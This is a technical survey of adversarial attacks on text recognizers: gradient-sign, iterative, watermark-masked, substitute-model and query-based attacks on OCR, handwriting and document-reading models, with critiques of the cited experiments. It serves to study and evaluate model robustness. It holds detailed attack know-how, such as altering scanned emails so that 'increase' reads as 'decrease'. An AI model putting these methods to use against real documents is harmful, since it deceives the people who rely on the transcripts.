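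The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the same attack. The original Carlini-Wagner objective compares the scores for a single label, so it does need rewriting for a string. Beerens and Higham rewrote it as a sum over tokens. FGSM needs only a different $J$. The attack that Xu and colleagues proposed as an alternative is in fact a close relative of FGSM. It starts with no perturbation and repeats

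$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\delta + \mu\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of an objective built on the CTC or attention loss, with its sign reversed for a targeted attack, and μ is the step size. The first pass is a fast gradient step for an ℓ2 budget. Replacing the division by the sign function and stopping after that pass would give FGSM. Xu and colleagues report no FGSM experiment, so their claim rests on an argument about loss functions and not on a failed attack.

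One step often seems to be enough, judging by their own step counts. On 4,000 word images from MJSynth, their untargeted attack on RARE succeeded after an average of 1.4 steps. Every success takes at least one step, so at least 60% of them took exactly one. RARE misreads 11.2% of the clean images, and the paper doesn't say whether these count as successes, so some of the one-step successes may be words it misread anyway. Even if all of those words are in the 60%, a single step still fooled RARE on about half of the images. The step counts may also leave out the computation needed to tune the attack.

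### FGSM against TrOCR

Beerens and Higham tested the smallest version of TrOCR, with 62 million parameters, on the 1,861 handwriting images in the IAM test set. They chose this version so that they could run more experiments, and because earlier work suggests that smaller models tend to resist attacks better. They didn't test the versions with 334 million and 558 million parameters.

To compare attacks, they took each method's perturbation $\Delta x$ and rescaled it to the same relative ℓ2 size, written here as $r$ to keep it separate from the max-norm budget:

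$$x' = x + r\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_2}\,\Delta x$$

In the untargeted tests, $r$ ranged from 0 to 0.0099. An FGSM perturbation of relative size $r$ changes every pixel by the same amount, $r$ times the root-mean-square pixel value. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this amount is at most $r$. The largest FGSM perturbation in these tests therefore changed each pixel by no more than 2.5 grey levels out of 255. The 2014 MNIST experiments allowed a per-pixel change at least 25 times as large.

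They compared FGSM with a Carlini-Wagner attack of up to 30 steps and with DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the nearest boundary between labels and moves just that far. Carlini-Wagner produced the highest mean character error rate at small sizes. FGSM produced a higher rate than Carlini-Wagner at larger sizes, but only after the error rate had passed 1. DeepFool was the weakest at every size.

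Beerens and Higham suggest that FGSM lags at small perturbation sizes because raising the total loss doesn't always change a token, and because much of the rise may come from one token. The gradient of cross-entropy supports this, since its value with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus one. The gradient is −0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and −0.4, or 40 times as large, for a token with probability 0.6, so the direction of the step depends mostly on the tokens that TrOCR is least sure of.

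The ℓ2 comparison also puts FGSM at a disadvantage. At ℓ2 length $s$, a step along the gradient raises the linear approximation of the loss by $s\lVert g \rVert_2$, while a sign step raises it by $s\lVert g \rVert_1/\sqrt{n}$. If a tenth of the pixels, those near the ink, have gradients of equal size and the rest have gradients close to zero, the sign step achieves only √0.1, or 32%, of the possible gain. Most of a handwritten line is blank paper, so much of an FGSM perturbation may fall on pixels that hardly affect the loss. Under a max-norm limit, changing those pixels would not reduce the change allowed to the others.

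FGSM's lead at larger perturbation sizes matters less than it seems, because a transcript with a character error rate above 1 is already useless, and a higher rate mostly means that the transcript is longer. Beerens and Higham attribute the high rates to inserted characters. In one of their Carlini-Wagner examples, the error rate fell when they made the perturbation ten times larger, because TrOCR began to output single letters, which add fewer characters than whole words.

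The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were also at a disadvantage at large sizes. Once a token is wrong, making it more wrong doesn't improve the Carlini-Wagner objective, so the optimizer shrinks the perturbation instead. Beerens and Higham then scaled the result up to sizes it wasn't optimized for. They didn't run PGD on the summed cross-entropy at each size, which would have been a fairer test of one step against many.

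Beerens and Higham are also somewhat unclear about what the error rates are measured against. They first define the rate against the true text in the dataset, but later describe comparing the output with TrOCR's reading of the clean image. The choice of reference affects the rates for tiny perturbations, but an error rate above 1 means the transcript is ruined in either case.

The targeted attack tried to replace a random token in each line with the token that TrOCR ranked tenth at that position. The attack succeeded only if the whole decoded line matched the new text exactly.

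| Attack | Iterations | Lines that matched the chosen text |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 8.5% |
| Backward Error | 5 | 8.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | up to 50 | 25.7% |

That is about 158 lines for FGSM and 478 for Carlini-Wagner. FGSM performed this poorly even though Beerens and Higham tried its perturbation at 130 sizes and counted a success if any size worked. They tested each Carlini-Wagner perturbation only at its original size, usually near $r$ = 0.003, because rescaling it made the attack fail.

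At each step, the Backward Error attack replaces the network with a linear approximation, solves for the smallest change that would produce the chosen text, and applies half of that change. Five steps did no better than one FGSM step, so recomputing the gradient a few times isn't enough by itself to improve on FGSM. Carlini-Wagner differs in both its objective and its number of steps, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

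The targeted perturbations are so small that saving the image as an 8-bit file could change the result. At $r$ = 0.0039, the largest size tested, FGSM changes each pixel by less than one grey level. Rounding would remove changes of less than half a level and increase larger ones to a full level. Beerens and Higham don't report testing saved files.

### Why destroying a line is easier than rewriting it

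To make TrOCR return a chosen text, an attacker has to make the required token win at every position:

$$Z^t_{y_t}(x') > \max_{k \neq y_t} Z^t_k(x') \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $Z^t_k$ is the score of token $k$ at position $t$. An untargeted attack succeeds if any other token in the vocabulary scores higher than the correct one at even one position.

An attacker might want to change one token in a line of 12. If the required new token has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is −0.999. If the other 11 tokens are already right, with probabilities of 0.99, their gradients are only −0.01. The one token therefore almost entirely determines the perturbation, which may change the others as a side effect. If each of the 11 has an independent 10% chance of changing, all of them stay the same only 31% of the time. In an untargeted attack, such changes would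 help the attacker.

Unlike FGSM, which takes only one step, an iterative attack can repair them. If a neighbouring token's probability falls to 0.3, its gradient grows to −0.7, and the next step pushes the probability back up.

The length of the step is also harder to get right. A step that is too short leaves the old token in place, while one that is too long may produce a third token or change the neighbouring ones. Beerens and Higham found that making their targeted perturbations larger generally didn't make them more successful. Changing a token also changes the context the decoder uses for every later token, so the network may read later words differently even if its representation of their pixels stays the same.

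### Iterative attacks that choose the text

With enough steps, attackers can choose the output quite reliably. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract's neural recognizer. Like Szegedy's group, they minimized a weighted sum, in this case of the CTC loss for the chosen text and the squared ℓ2 size of the change, taking 1,000 optimization steps per image. They tested 120 pairs of similar-looking antonyms, such as "hire" and "fire", in four typefaces with four styles each. Tesseract returned the antonym for 79% of the words in regular Courier and for up to 97% in other fonts.

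They avoided untargeted attacks because these may produce gibberish that a human reader would notice, or an image that Tesseract rejects. A single antonym reads naturally and can reverse a sentence's meaning. In an email about NATO forces in Afghanistan, they changed "increase" to "decrease" in two places, so that the United States appeared to be cutting its commitment. Words from their short list occur in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection containing that email. They also altered images of 250 film reviews, which reduced the accuracy of a program that judged the tone of the transcripts from 100% to 0%. However, they had selected those reviews because changing the text directly already fooled the program.

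Song and Shmatikov also point out that recognizing text differs from assigning a single label because the network's reading of a letter depends on its neighbours. A perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may therefore not turn "internally" into "externally", so an attacker can't prepare a set of adversarial letters and paste them together. FGSM on a sequence loss avoids this problem because it computes the gradient from the whole line.

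Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, attacked CRNN on three sets of word images, using a common word of the same length as the target. Their contribution was a way to avoid searching for the balance between text and distortion. They treat the two weights as extra variables. With $a$ for the weight on distortion and $b$ for the weight on the text loss, their attack minimizes

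$$aD + b\,(L_{\text{CTC}} + 1) - \log a - T \log b$$

where $D$ is the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation and $T$ is the number of columns. Setting the derivatives with respect to the weights to zero gives $a = 1/D$ and $b = T/(L_{\text{CTC}} + 1)$. The weight on distortion therefore grows as the perturbation shrinks, and the weight on the text loss grows towards $T$ as the network comes to read the chosen word.

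The attack succeeded on at least 99.96% of the images in each set and took an average of 480 to 682 steps. With a poorly chosen fixed weight, the success rate fell as low as 39%. A long search for the best weight gave smaller perturbations but took about 2,000 to 6,800 steps.

Most of those steps make the change less visible. When Yuan and colleagues attacked strips of MNIST digits, the alignment between columns and digits usually settled in under 100 steps, and the rest of the run mainly shrank the perturbation. An attacker who cares only about the transcript needs far fewer steps than these averages.

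Xu and colleagues reduced the counts further. They attacked five recognizers, three with CTC and two with attention, on nine sets of word images, and allowed changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Recognizer | Chosen change | Success | Steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Tesseract | word to antonym | 79–97% | 1,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues | CRNN | word to another of equal length | 99.96–100% | 480–682 on average |
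| Xu and colleagues | five scene-text models | two letters substituted | 99.2–100% | 14–61 on average |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the targets and recognizers differ. None of the three studies reports a one-step attack on text.

On images from SynthText, Xu and colleagues' targeted attack fooled CRNN every time, but their untargeted attack succeeded only 92.3% of the time. This is surprising because any image that CRNN misreads as a chosen wrong word also counts as an untargeted success, so the untargeted attack should have done at least as well. Moving away from the right text seems to have worked less well than moving towards a specific wrong one, much as on the ImageNet photographs. If untargeted FGSM fails on a word recognizer, an evaluator should therefore try a few targets before calling the model robust.

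### Hiding the noise on a white page

In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) complain that FGSM and most other gradient attacks leave obvious noise on a white page. On pure white paper, only dark specks of FGSM noise remain after clipping.

Their answer is to allow changes only inside the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. They use the momentum iterative method, which takes many small sign steps like those of the basic iterative method but bases each sign on a running sum of past gradients. At every step, a mask cancels the changes outside the watermark. (They print the targeted steps with a plus sign, which would move the image away from the target, so presumably the code subtracts.)

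Chen and Xu tested this on a CTC recognizer with 5,989 characters, mostly Chinese, trying to change one character in each of 158 sentences. The budget was 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Noise over the whole image produced the chosen text in 92.4% of cases, compared with 87.3% for noise around the edges of the characters, which resembles a printing defect, and 60.8% for noise inside a fixed, centred watermark.

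In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) chose the watermark's position automatically. They ran an ordinary attack, found the largest area it changed, and placed the watermark there. On Calamari-OCR, an English recognizer that uses CTC, this produced the chosen text every time, with about 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps on average than attacks on the unmarked page. The perturbation figure can't include the grey watermark itself, because darkening white paper to the watermark's shade changes a pixel by 81 grey levels. At that shade, a mark covering just 0.2% of the image would exceed some of the mean squared changes they report.

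Watermarks can cause errors without any gradient. A plain watermark reduced Calamari-OCR's accuracy from 100% to 6.6% for words in Courier, which has thin strokes, and to between 53% and 77% for four other fonts. In Chen and Xu's test, a plain watermark caused errors in 37.9% of the sentences. A test of an untargeted watermark attack therefore needs a plain watermark as a control, to separate the errors due to the gradient from those the watermark would have caused anyway.

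In the FAWA tests, Chen and colleagues compared max-norm and ℓ2 steps on an unmarked page. Max-norm steps, like FGSM, change every affected pixel by the same amount. The max-norm attack produced the wrong text in about 11 steps, compared with 43 to 62 for the ℓ2 attack, but its mean squared change was roughly six to seven times as large, and it left obvious noise over the white background.

They also found that deleting a letter takes less perturbation than inserting or replacing one. In Courier, the mean squared change was 3.2 for a deletion, 11.6 for an insertion and at least 10.5 for a replacement. They attribute this to the network assigning the blank to a blurred letter, which CTC then drops from the output. This fits the two-column example above, where the loss gradient pointed towards the blank.

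One step can be enough to produce a chosen text if that text is close to what the network already reads. Chen and colleagues used their method in reverse, with the true word as the target, to make watermarked words readable again. For four of the five fonts, this took one step on average and returned accuracy to 100%. Many of these words were already readable, and the steps followed the gradient's values instead of its signs, so the experiment didn't test FGSM itself. But it suggests that one-step rewriting fails mainly when the chosen text is far from the network's current reading.

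FGSM could use the same mask. With $\Omega_i$ = 1 inside the watermark and 0 outside it, the attack becomes

$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\Omega \odot \text{sign}(g)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rise in the linear approximation, before clipping, is ε times the sum of $|g_i|$ inside the mask, so the attacker loses little if the watermark covers the pixels with the largest gradients. Neither watermark study reports this one-step version.

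### Models that read whole documents

In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions about a document directly from its image. They used 1,000 invoice-related documents with five questions each. The attacker knows the model, its preprocessing and the question, and tries to make the model give a chosen answer, several chosen answers at once, or any wrong answers. The perturbation is bounded in max norm and may cover the whole page or only a patch, such as a stamp or logo.

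Pintore and colleagues describe a PGD attack, which can be refined with momentum or an adaptive optimizer. All of these versions take many steps. They backpropagate the gradient through the preprocessing to the original page, and after each step they round the pixels to whole grey levels so that the result remains a valid image file. Each model prepares its images differently, so they had to reconstruct these pipelines before they could compute useful gradients.

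In early trials, the usual sum of token cross-entropies stopped improving before the models gave the chosen answers. They therefore designed another loss, mainly to improve the attack on Donut:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_t[k] - z_t[y_t]\Big)$$

Here $z_t[k]$ is the score of token $k$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the required token. The term for a position is zero once the required token has the highest score, so the optimizer works only on the tokens that are still wrong. This is almost the same as the targeted Carlini-Wagner term that Beerens and Higham used on TrOCR, except that it is averaged instead of summed.

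This loss would probably suit FGSM less well than PGD. A token that is barely ahead has no effect on the gradient, so FGSM's single step can remove its lead. PGD can correct this in the next step.

Pintore and colleagues say that attacks with full access to the model give an upper bound on how effective attacks can be, but only the best possible white-box attack would do that. They had also hoped that a perturbation built to spoil the answers to several questions would work on questions the attacker didn't know, but in practice it didn't seem to.

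## Attacks on recognizers whose gradients are hidden

Most commercial OCR services return text and keep their weights private, so an attacker can't compute the input gradient that FGSM needs. Attackers usually compute the gradient on a different model instead and rely on transfer, meaning that the altered image also fools the service. They can also estimate the gradient from the service's outputs, or search for pixels to change without using a gradient.

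### Why a perturbation carries over

Let $g$ be the input gradient of the attacker's own model and $h$ the input gradient of the target model at the same image. In the linear approximation, an FGSM step computed from $g$ raises the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon\, h \cdot \text{sign}(g) = \varepsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |h_i| - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |h_i|\Big)$$

This dot product only has to be positive, and ε large enough to move the image across the target's boundary, so the two gradients don't have to be close. In the earlier example of 784 pixels with weights of size 0.1, a step with every sign right shifted the score by 19.6. With only 60% of the signs right, the shift is still 3.9, more than five times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

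Goodfellow and colleagues also predicted that different models would give an adversarial digit the same wrong label. They argued that ordinary networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they generated adversarial digits using a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the other model were both wrong, the softmax classifier output the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

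The figures drop to 54.6% and 16.0% across all of the maxout network's mistakes, including those where the other model was right. Dividing these by the earlier figures shows that about 65% of the images that fooled the maxout network also fooled the softmax classifier, and about 29% fooled the RBF network. The RBF network is the least linear of the three, so its low transfer rate fits the theory. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

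Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer on MNIST more widely. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. At ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, over 94% of the FGSM examples made on one logistic regression model fooled another, and at least 49% of those made on one deep network fooled another. In a second test, with ε = 0.25 for FGSM, examples made on logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. FGSM could not be used on every source model, and the attack used on decision trees changed the images much less than the other attacks did, which may explain the lowest rates.

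### Building a substitute from queries

An attacker without the target's training data needs another way to get a similar model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained one on the target's own answers:

1. Collect a few seed images and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. From each image $x$, make a new one, $x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x F_{\ell}(x))$, where $F_{\ell}$ is the substitute's output for the label $\ell$ that the target gave.
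4. Ask the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute, and repeat.
5. Run FGSM on the finished substitute and send the results to the target.

The third step also follows the sign of a gradient, but it does so to choose informative images to send to the target. It moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, since the target's labels are most useful there. Substitutes trained on the target's labels for random noise learned nothing. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

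The team uploaded the MNIST training set to three commercial machine-learning platforms, each of which automatically trained a digit classifier for the team to attack. MetaMind's classifier had an accuracy of 94.97% and returned only labels. With a substitute model whose training started from 150 MNIST test digits, the attack made MetaMind's classifier misclassify 84.24% of the adversarial images at ε = 0.3. The rate was 78.72% with a substitute whose training started from 100 digits that the team drew on a laptop trackpad, although that substitute classified only 67.00% of clean digits correctly. Evidently, a substitute's gradient signs can be useful even when its accuracy is low.

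Papernot and colleagues then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, again at ε = 0.3, with a deep network or logistic regression as the substitute:

| Target and substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries, refined method | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, deep network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Amazon, logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Google, deep network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |
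| Google, logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |

Each percentage is the share of attacked digits that the target misread. The refined method reverses the direction of the third step every few rounds. After the early rounds, it extends only a random sample of the images.

These rates are less alarming than they look because both targets already misread about 8% of clean digits. Amazon's documentation also described its model as logistic regression, which FGSM defeats almost completely. The perturbation limit was also larger than in the 2014 experiments. On a network that the team trained locally, 22.35% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to erase the digit altogether.

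The substitute's architecture affected transfer somewhat. Across nine architectures at ε = 0.4, the transfer rate to the local network ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and removing the convolutional layers lowered it most. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless call the effect of architecture limited.

A further test examined whether gradient signs agree between models. The chi-square statistic for dependence was at least 61,403 for each substitute paired with the target, compared with 596 for random signs. The agreement was strongest in the centre of the image, where the ink is. But the statistic is a poor predictor of transfer, since the substitute whose adversarial examples transferred best had the lowest value.

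Another of their results makes the 2014 test harder to interpret. As ε grew, the MetaMind model came to classify most attacked digits as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. Two models that tend to give the same few wrong answers would often agree even if their gradients had little else in common. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how often their models would have agreed for this reason alone.

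### Hidden gradients as a defence

A defence that only degrades the target's own gradient won't stop an attack that uses a substitute with a good enough gradient. Defensive distillation, which can make gradients round to zero, is one such defence. FGSM had little effect when run directly on a distilled network, but examples made with an undistilled substitute fooled the network at all three distillation settings that Papernot and colleagues tried.

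They found the same pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, attacks using the network's own gradient caused errors on 10.12% of the digits, while attacks using the substitute's gradient caused errors on 38.54%. A transferred attack that causes more errors than a direct one is a warning sign of gradient masking. The 2014 paper had already reported a milder case, in which the adversarially trained maxout network misread 17.9% of the digits attacked with its own gradient and 19.6% of those attacked with an ordinary network's gradient.

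A network trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 did much better, misreading only 1.31% of the adversarial digits made on the substitute with the same ε. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that training on larger perturbations gives real protection. But they tested the network only with one-step attacks, and Tramèr's group later showed that an MNIST network can withstand one-step attacks and still fail against PGD.

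### Why more steps may not help, and what momentum adds

Against a known model, many small steps nearly always work better than one large step. Wiyatno and colleagues note that one large step can work better when the examples are transferred to another model, because Kurakin's group had found that examples from the basic iterative method transfer less well than FGSM examples.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* explains this by how closely each attack fits the attacked model. A single long step "underfits" the model because it relies on a linear approximation that may be wrong at that distance. An iterative attack follows the model's loss closely, including details that other models don't share. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) likewise describes iterative FGSM as overfitting, since it can reduce the attacked model's accuracy to 0% while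 barely changing the features inside a network.

FGSM examples may also transfer better than iterative ones simply because they change the image more. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, apart from clipping. In an iterative attack with the same ε, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end near where it began, so the total change can be smaller.

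The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Chen and Xu used for their watermarks, comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). With $m$ for the running sum of gradients, the update is

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\text{sign}(m_{k+1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the old sum to keep. With μ = 0, this is the ordinary iterative method. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Without momentum, the pixel goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running sums are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel goes up every time and uses the whole budget. Momentum keeps the pixel moving in the direction of its average gradient, which other models are more likely to share.

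The improvement has limits. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021), the best earlier momentum method succeeded less than 52% of the time on average in black-box tests.

Tamura and colleagues compared these attacks on characters, using their recordings of pen movements. They made the examples on one convolutional network and sent each to other networks once, with no feedback. The table gives the accuracy of the networks that received them, with the same ε for all three attacks within each set of characters:

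| Characters and target | Clean | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 98.8% | 82.8% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| Digits, transformer | 98.2% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Lowercase letters, convolutional network | 97.7% | 79.4% | 85.8% | 74.2% |
| Lowercase letters, transformer | 94.8% | 85.2% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| Chinese characters, convolutional network | 94.8% | 78.5% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
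| Chinese characters, transformer | 96.3% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

On the network that supplied the gradients, PGD had cut the accuracy on digits to 12.4%, against 73.8% for FGSM. PGD's 61-point lead shrank to about 9 points on a second convolutional network and 1 point on the transformer. For lowercase letters, FGSM transferred better than PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most damaging with full access but mostly transferred worst, leaving the second convolutional network with 93.9% accuracy on digits. It searches for the smallest change that fools the original network, which can be too small to fool a model whose decision boundary is slightly further away.

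Momentum helped most when attacks were transferred between networks of similar design. The transformer still read at least 84% of the characters correctly under all of these attacks, so whether an attack used one step or many mattered less than the difference between the two networks.

### Arabic letters

*Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* tests transfer on images of letters. The attacker computes FGSM and PGD perturbations on EfficientNet, a convolutional network, and applies them to four small networks designed for phones and similar devices. The letters come from AHCD, which has 3,360 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, and from IFHCDB, a Farsi collection from which the researchers kept the Arabic letters, with 12,440 larger test images. The researchers also tried Gaussian noise and Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels while checking the target's responses.

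| Letters and target | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Gaussian noise | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCD, MobileNet | 94.91% | 50.19% | 50.01% | 3.54% | 0.21% |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet | 95.00% | 65.73% | 65.73% | 7.65% | 84.13% |
| AHCD, ShuffleNet | 95.15% | 17.80% | 17.80% | 3.57% | 0.51% |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 86.13% | 19.62% | 19.83% | 9.05% | 0.06% |
| IFHCDB, MobileNet | 98.08% | 85.10% | 85.21% | 28.17% | 0.02% |
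| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet | 95.01% | 58.09% | 58.83% | 46.27% | 0.00% |
| IFHCDB, ShuffleNet | 97.82% | 10.93% | 10.92% | 28.99% | 0.00% |
| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 91.97% | 3.95% | 3.98% | 24.70% | 5.42% |

The accuracies are hard to interpret because the study reports neither ε nor the strength of the noise. Taken at face value, they suggest that transferred FGSM severely degrades some of these recognizers and barely affects others.

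The most puzzling result is that random noise did more damage than FGSM in six of the eight cases. A perturbation whose signs are even slightly better than random should do more damage than noise of the same size, so the most likely explanation is that the noise was much stronger. Under noise, ShuffleNet's accuracy on AHCD fell to about 3.57%, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer to every image if the 28 Arabic letters were equally common. Noise that strong may well be visible. The researchers describe the attacked images as almost imperceptibly changed but report no test with readers.

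The FGSM and PGD results are also oddly close, matching to the second decimal place in two rows. Different perturbations would normally fool slightly different sets of letters. The PGD settings may have produced almost the same perturbations as FGSM, but the study doesn't give the step size or number of steps.

Pixle was the strongest attack in most cases, though oddly not against SqueezeNet on AHCD. Human readers also need to check its results, because some Arabic letters differ only in their dots. An attack that moves pixels around a 32-by-32 image might turn one letter into another, and the network's new answer would then be right.

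### Estimating a gradient from the transcript

Transfer attacks are harder to mount against a model that reads whole pages, because training a substitute would take a very large set of labelled documents. Sun and colleagues instead tried to estimate DeepSeek-OCR's gradient from its transcripts. The model's weights are public, but the researchers treated it as a service that accepts an image and returns text.

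To get a number to minimize, they compare the new transcript $a$ with the clean one $b$:

$$\rho = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

$M$ is the total length of the matching blocks of text, so ρ is 1 for identical transcripts and 0 for transcripts with nothing in common. The attack adds a pattern of random noise $u_i$ to the image, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two results. Averaging over $q$ patterns gives

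$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{\rho(x + hu_i) - \rho(x - hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

where $h$ sets the strength of the noise. With four patterns, each round takes eight calls to the model plus one to check the updated image. Twenty rounds and one reading of the clean page make at most 181 calls.

This attack differs from FGSM in that it estimates the gradient and takes many steps with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each pixel. Its first step, however, is similar to FGSM. Adam divides the gradient by its own size, which on the first step leaves only the sign, so almost every pixel moves by the learning rate of 0.03, nearly the whole budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

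Sun and colleagues emphasize that the number of calls doesn't grow with the size of the image, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the image gets larger. For a smooth loss, the cosine similarity between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/d}$ for $q$ patterns and an image with $d$ values. A colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so four patterns give a cosine of about 0.001. The loss here isn't smooth, and if neither noisy copy changes the transcript, the estimate for that pattern is zero.

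The pilot attacks failed, as one would expect with so weak a signal. An attack counted as successful if it brought ρ down to 0.05 or less, and none of the attacks on the nine English pages did. The targeted runs on Chinese pages didn't change the transcript at all.

The threshold is very strict, so the nine failed attacks may still have damaged the transcripts. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the model got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, yet ρ was 0.0571, which still counts as a failure. ρ also depends on length as well as content, so even if that output had contained the full clean transcript, ρ could not have been above 0.44.

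A page-reading model can fail badly after a change that is hard to see, at least on a page chosen for display. It is unknown whether the estimated gradient contributed to the failure, because Sun and colleagues had not yet run their controls with plain noise, blur and compression, or measured how much the transcript varies when the model reads the same clean page repeatedly. The Arabic results show how much damage noise can do without any gradient. Sun and colleagues also did not try perturbations transferred from another document model or FGSM with the model's real gradient, either of which could be much more effective than a gradient estimated from 181 calls.

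### Changing a few pixels

Some black-box attacks on text change only a few pixels. In *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2025) attacked pix2tex, which converts images of formulas into LaTeX code. They thinned each symbol to a line one pixel wide and searched only along those lines for 15 to 25 pixels to change. This altered the LaTeX for 95% to 98% of their 40 images, compared with 80% to 83% when they searched the whole image. Random search worked better than two more elaborate optimizers.

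They then gave the altered images to ChatGPT, which changed the meaning of the formula in 70% of cases, but also did so for 28% of the clean images. The study doesn't report a comparison with changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels on the symbols, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the search.

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) studies recognizers that first convert the page to pure black and white. A small FGSM step usually disappears in that conversion, so the paper measures an attack by the number of pixels it flips. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to flip ten pixels in a 28-by-28 image, too many for the attacker to try them all and pick the best. But the attacker sees the probabilities that the recognizer assigns to its answers and can use them to guide the search.

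The paper's main application is cheques, where one model reads the amount in figures and another reads it in words. To change the amount, an attacker has to make both models return the same wrong sum.

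## Tests after image processing and printing, and in CAPTCHAs

Before a recognizer reads a text image, a program may convert the image to black and white, smooth it, or compress it, and someone may print and scan it. Each step changes pixel values, so any of them can weaken or remove an FGSM perturbation.

### When thresholding removes the whole attack

Thresholding sets every pixel at or above a chosen value to 1 and every other pixel to 0. Suppose a clean image contains only 0s and 1s, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, which is below 0.5. A pixel that starts at 0 ends no higher than ε, so thresholding returns it to 0. A pixel that starts at 1 ends no lower than 1 − ε, which is above 0.5, so thresholding returns it to 1. With $T$ for thresholding,

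$$x_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon < 0.5 \quad \Rightarrow \quad T(x_i + \eta_i) = x_i$$

The recognizer therefore receives exactly the clean image. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the perturbation, so it covers PGD as well as FGSM. It also holds if the attacker knows about the thresholding. At ε = 0.25, the perturbation limit used in the 2014 experiments, thresholding would undo any attack on a truly two-valued image of a digit.

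Bit-depth reduction is the same operation with more shades. Rounding each pixel to the nearest of $L$ evenly spaced levels restores a perturbed two-valued image if ε is below $1/(2(L-1))$. That limit is 0.5 for two levels but only about 0.07 for eight, so keeping more shades gives less protection.

### Grey edges, faint ink and large budgets

The proof doesn't cover the grey pixels that scanned characters usually have along the edges of their strokes. A pixel with value $v$ is safe only if $|v - 0.5| > \varepsilon$. At ε = 0.25, an attacker can flip pixels with values between 0.25 and 0.75. A pixel at 0.45 needs a change of only 0.05, which thresholding then enlarges to a full step from 0 to 1.

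The earlier linear model, with 784 pixels and weights of size 0.1, can be used to estimate how much of the attack survives thresholding. Suppose 78 of the pixels are grey, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.25, about 39 of them are close enough to the threshold to flip. Each can flip in only one direction, which helps the attacker about half the time. About 20 useful flips of 0.1 each shift the score by 2, compared with around 10 for the clipped attack without thresholding. This smaller shift may still be enough to change how an ambiguous character is classified.

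Faint writing has a smaller safety margin. If ink is 0.6 and paper is 0, an attacker can erase the ink with any ε above 0.1. Once ε exceeds 0.5, every pixel can cross the threshold, so the attacker can produce any black-and-white image.

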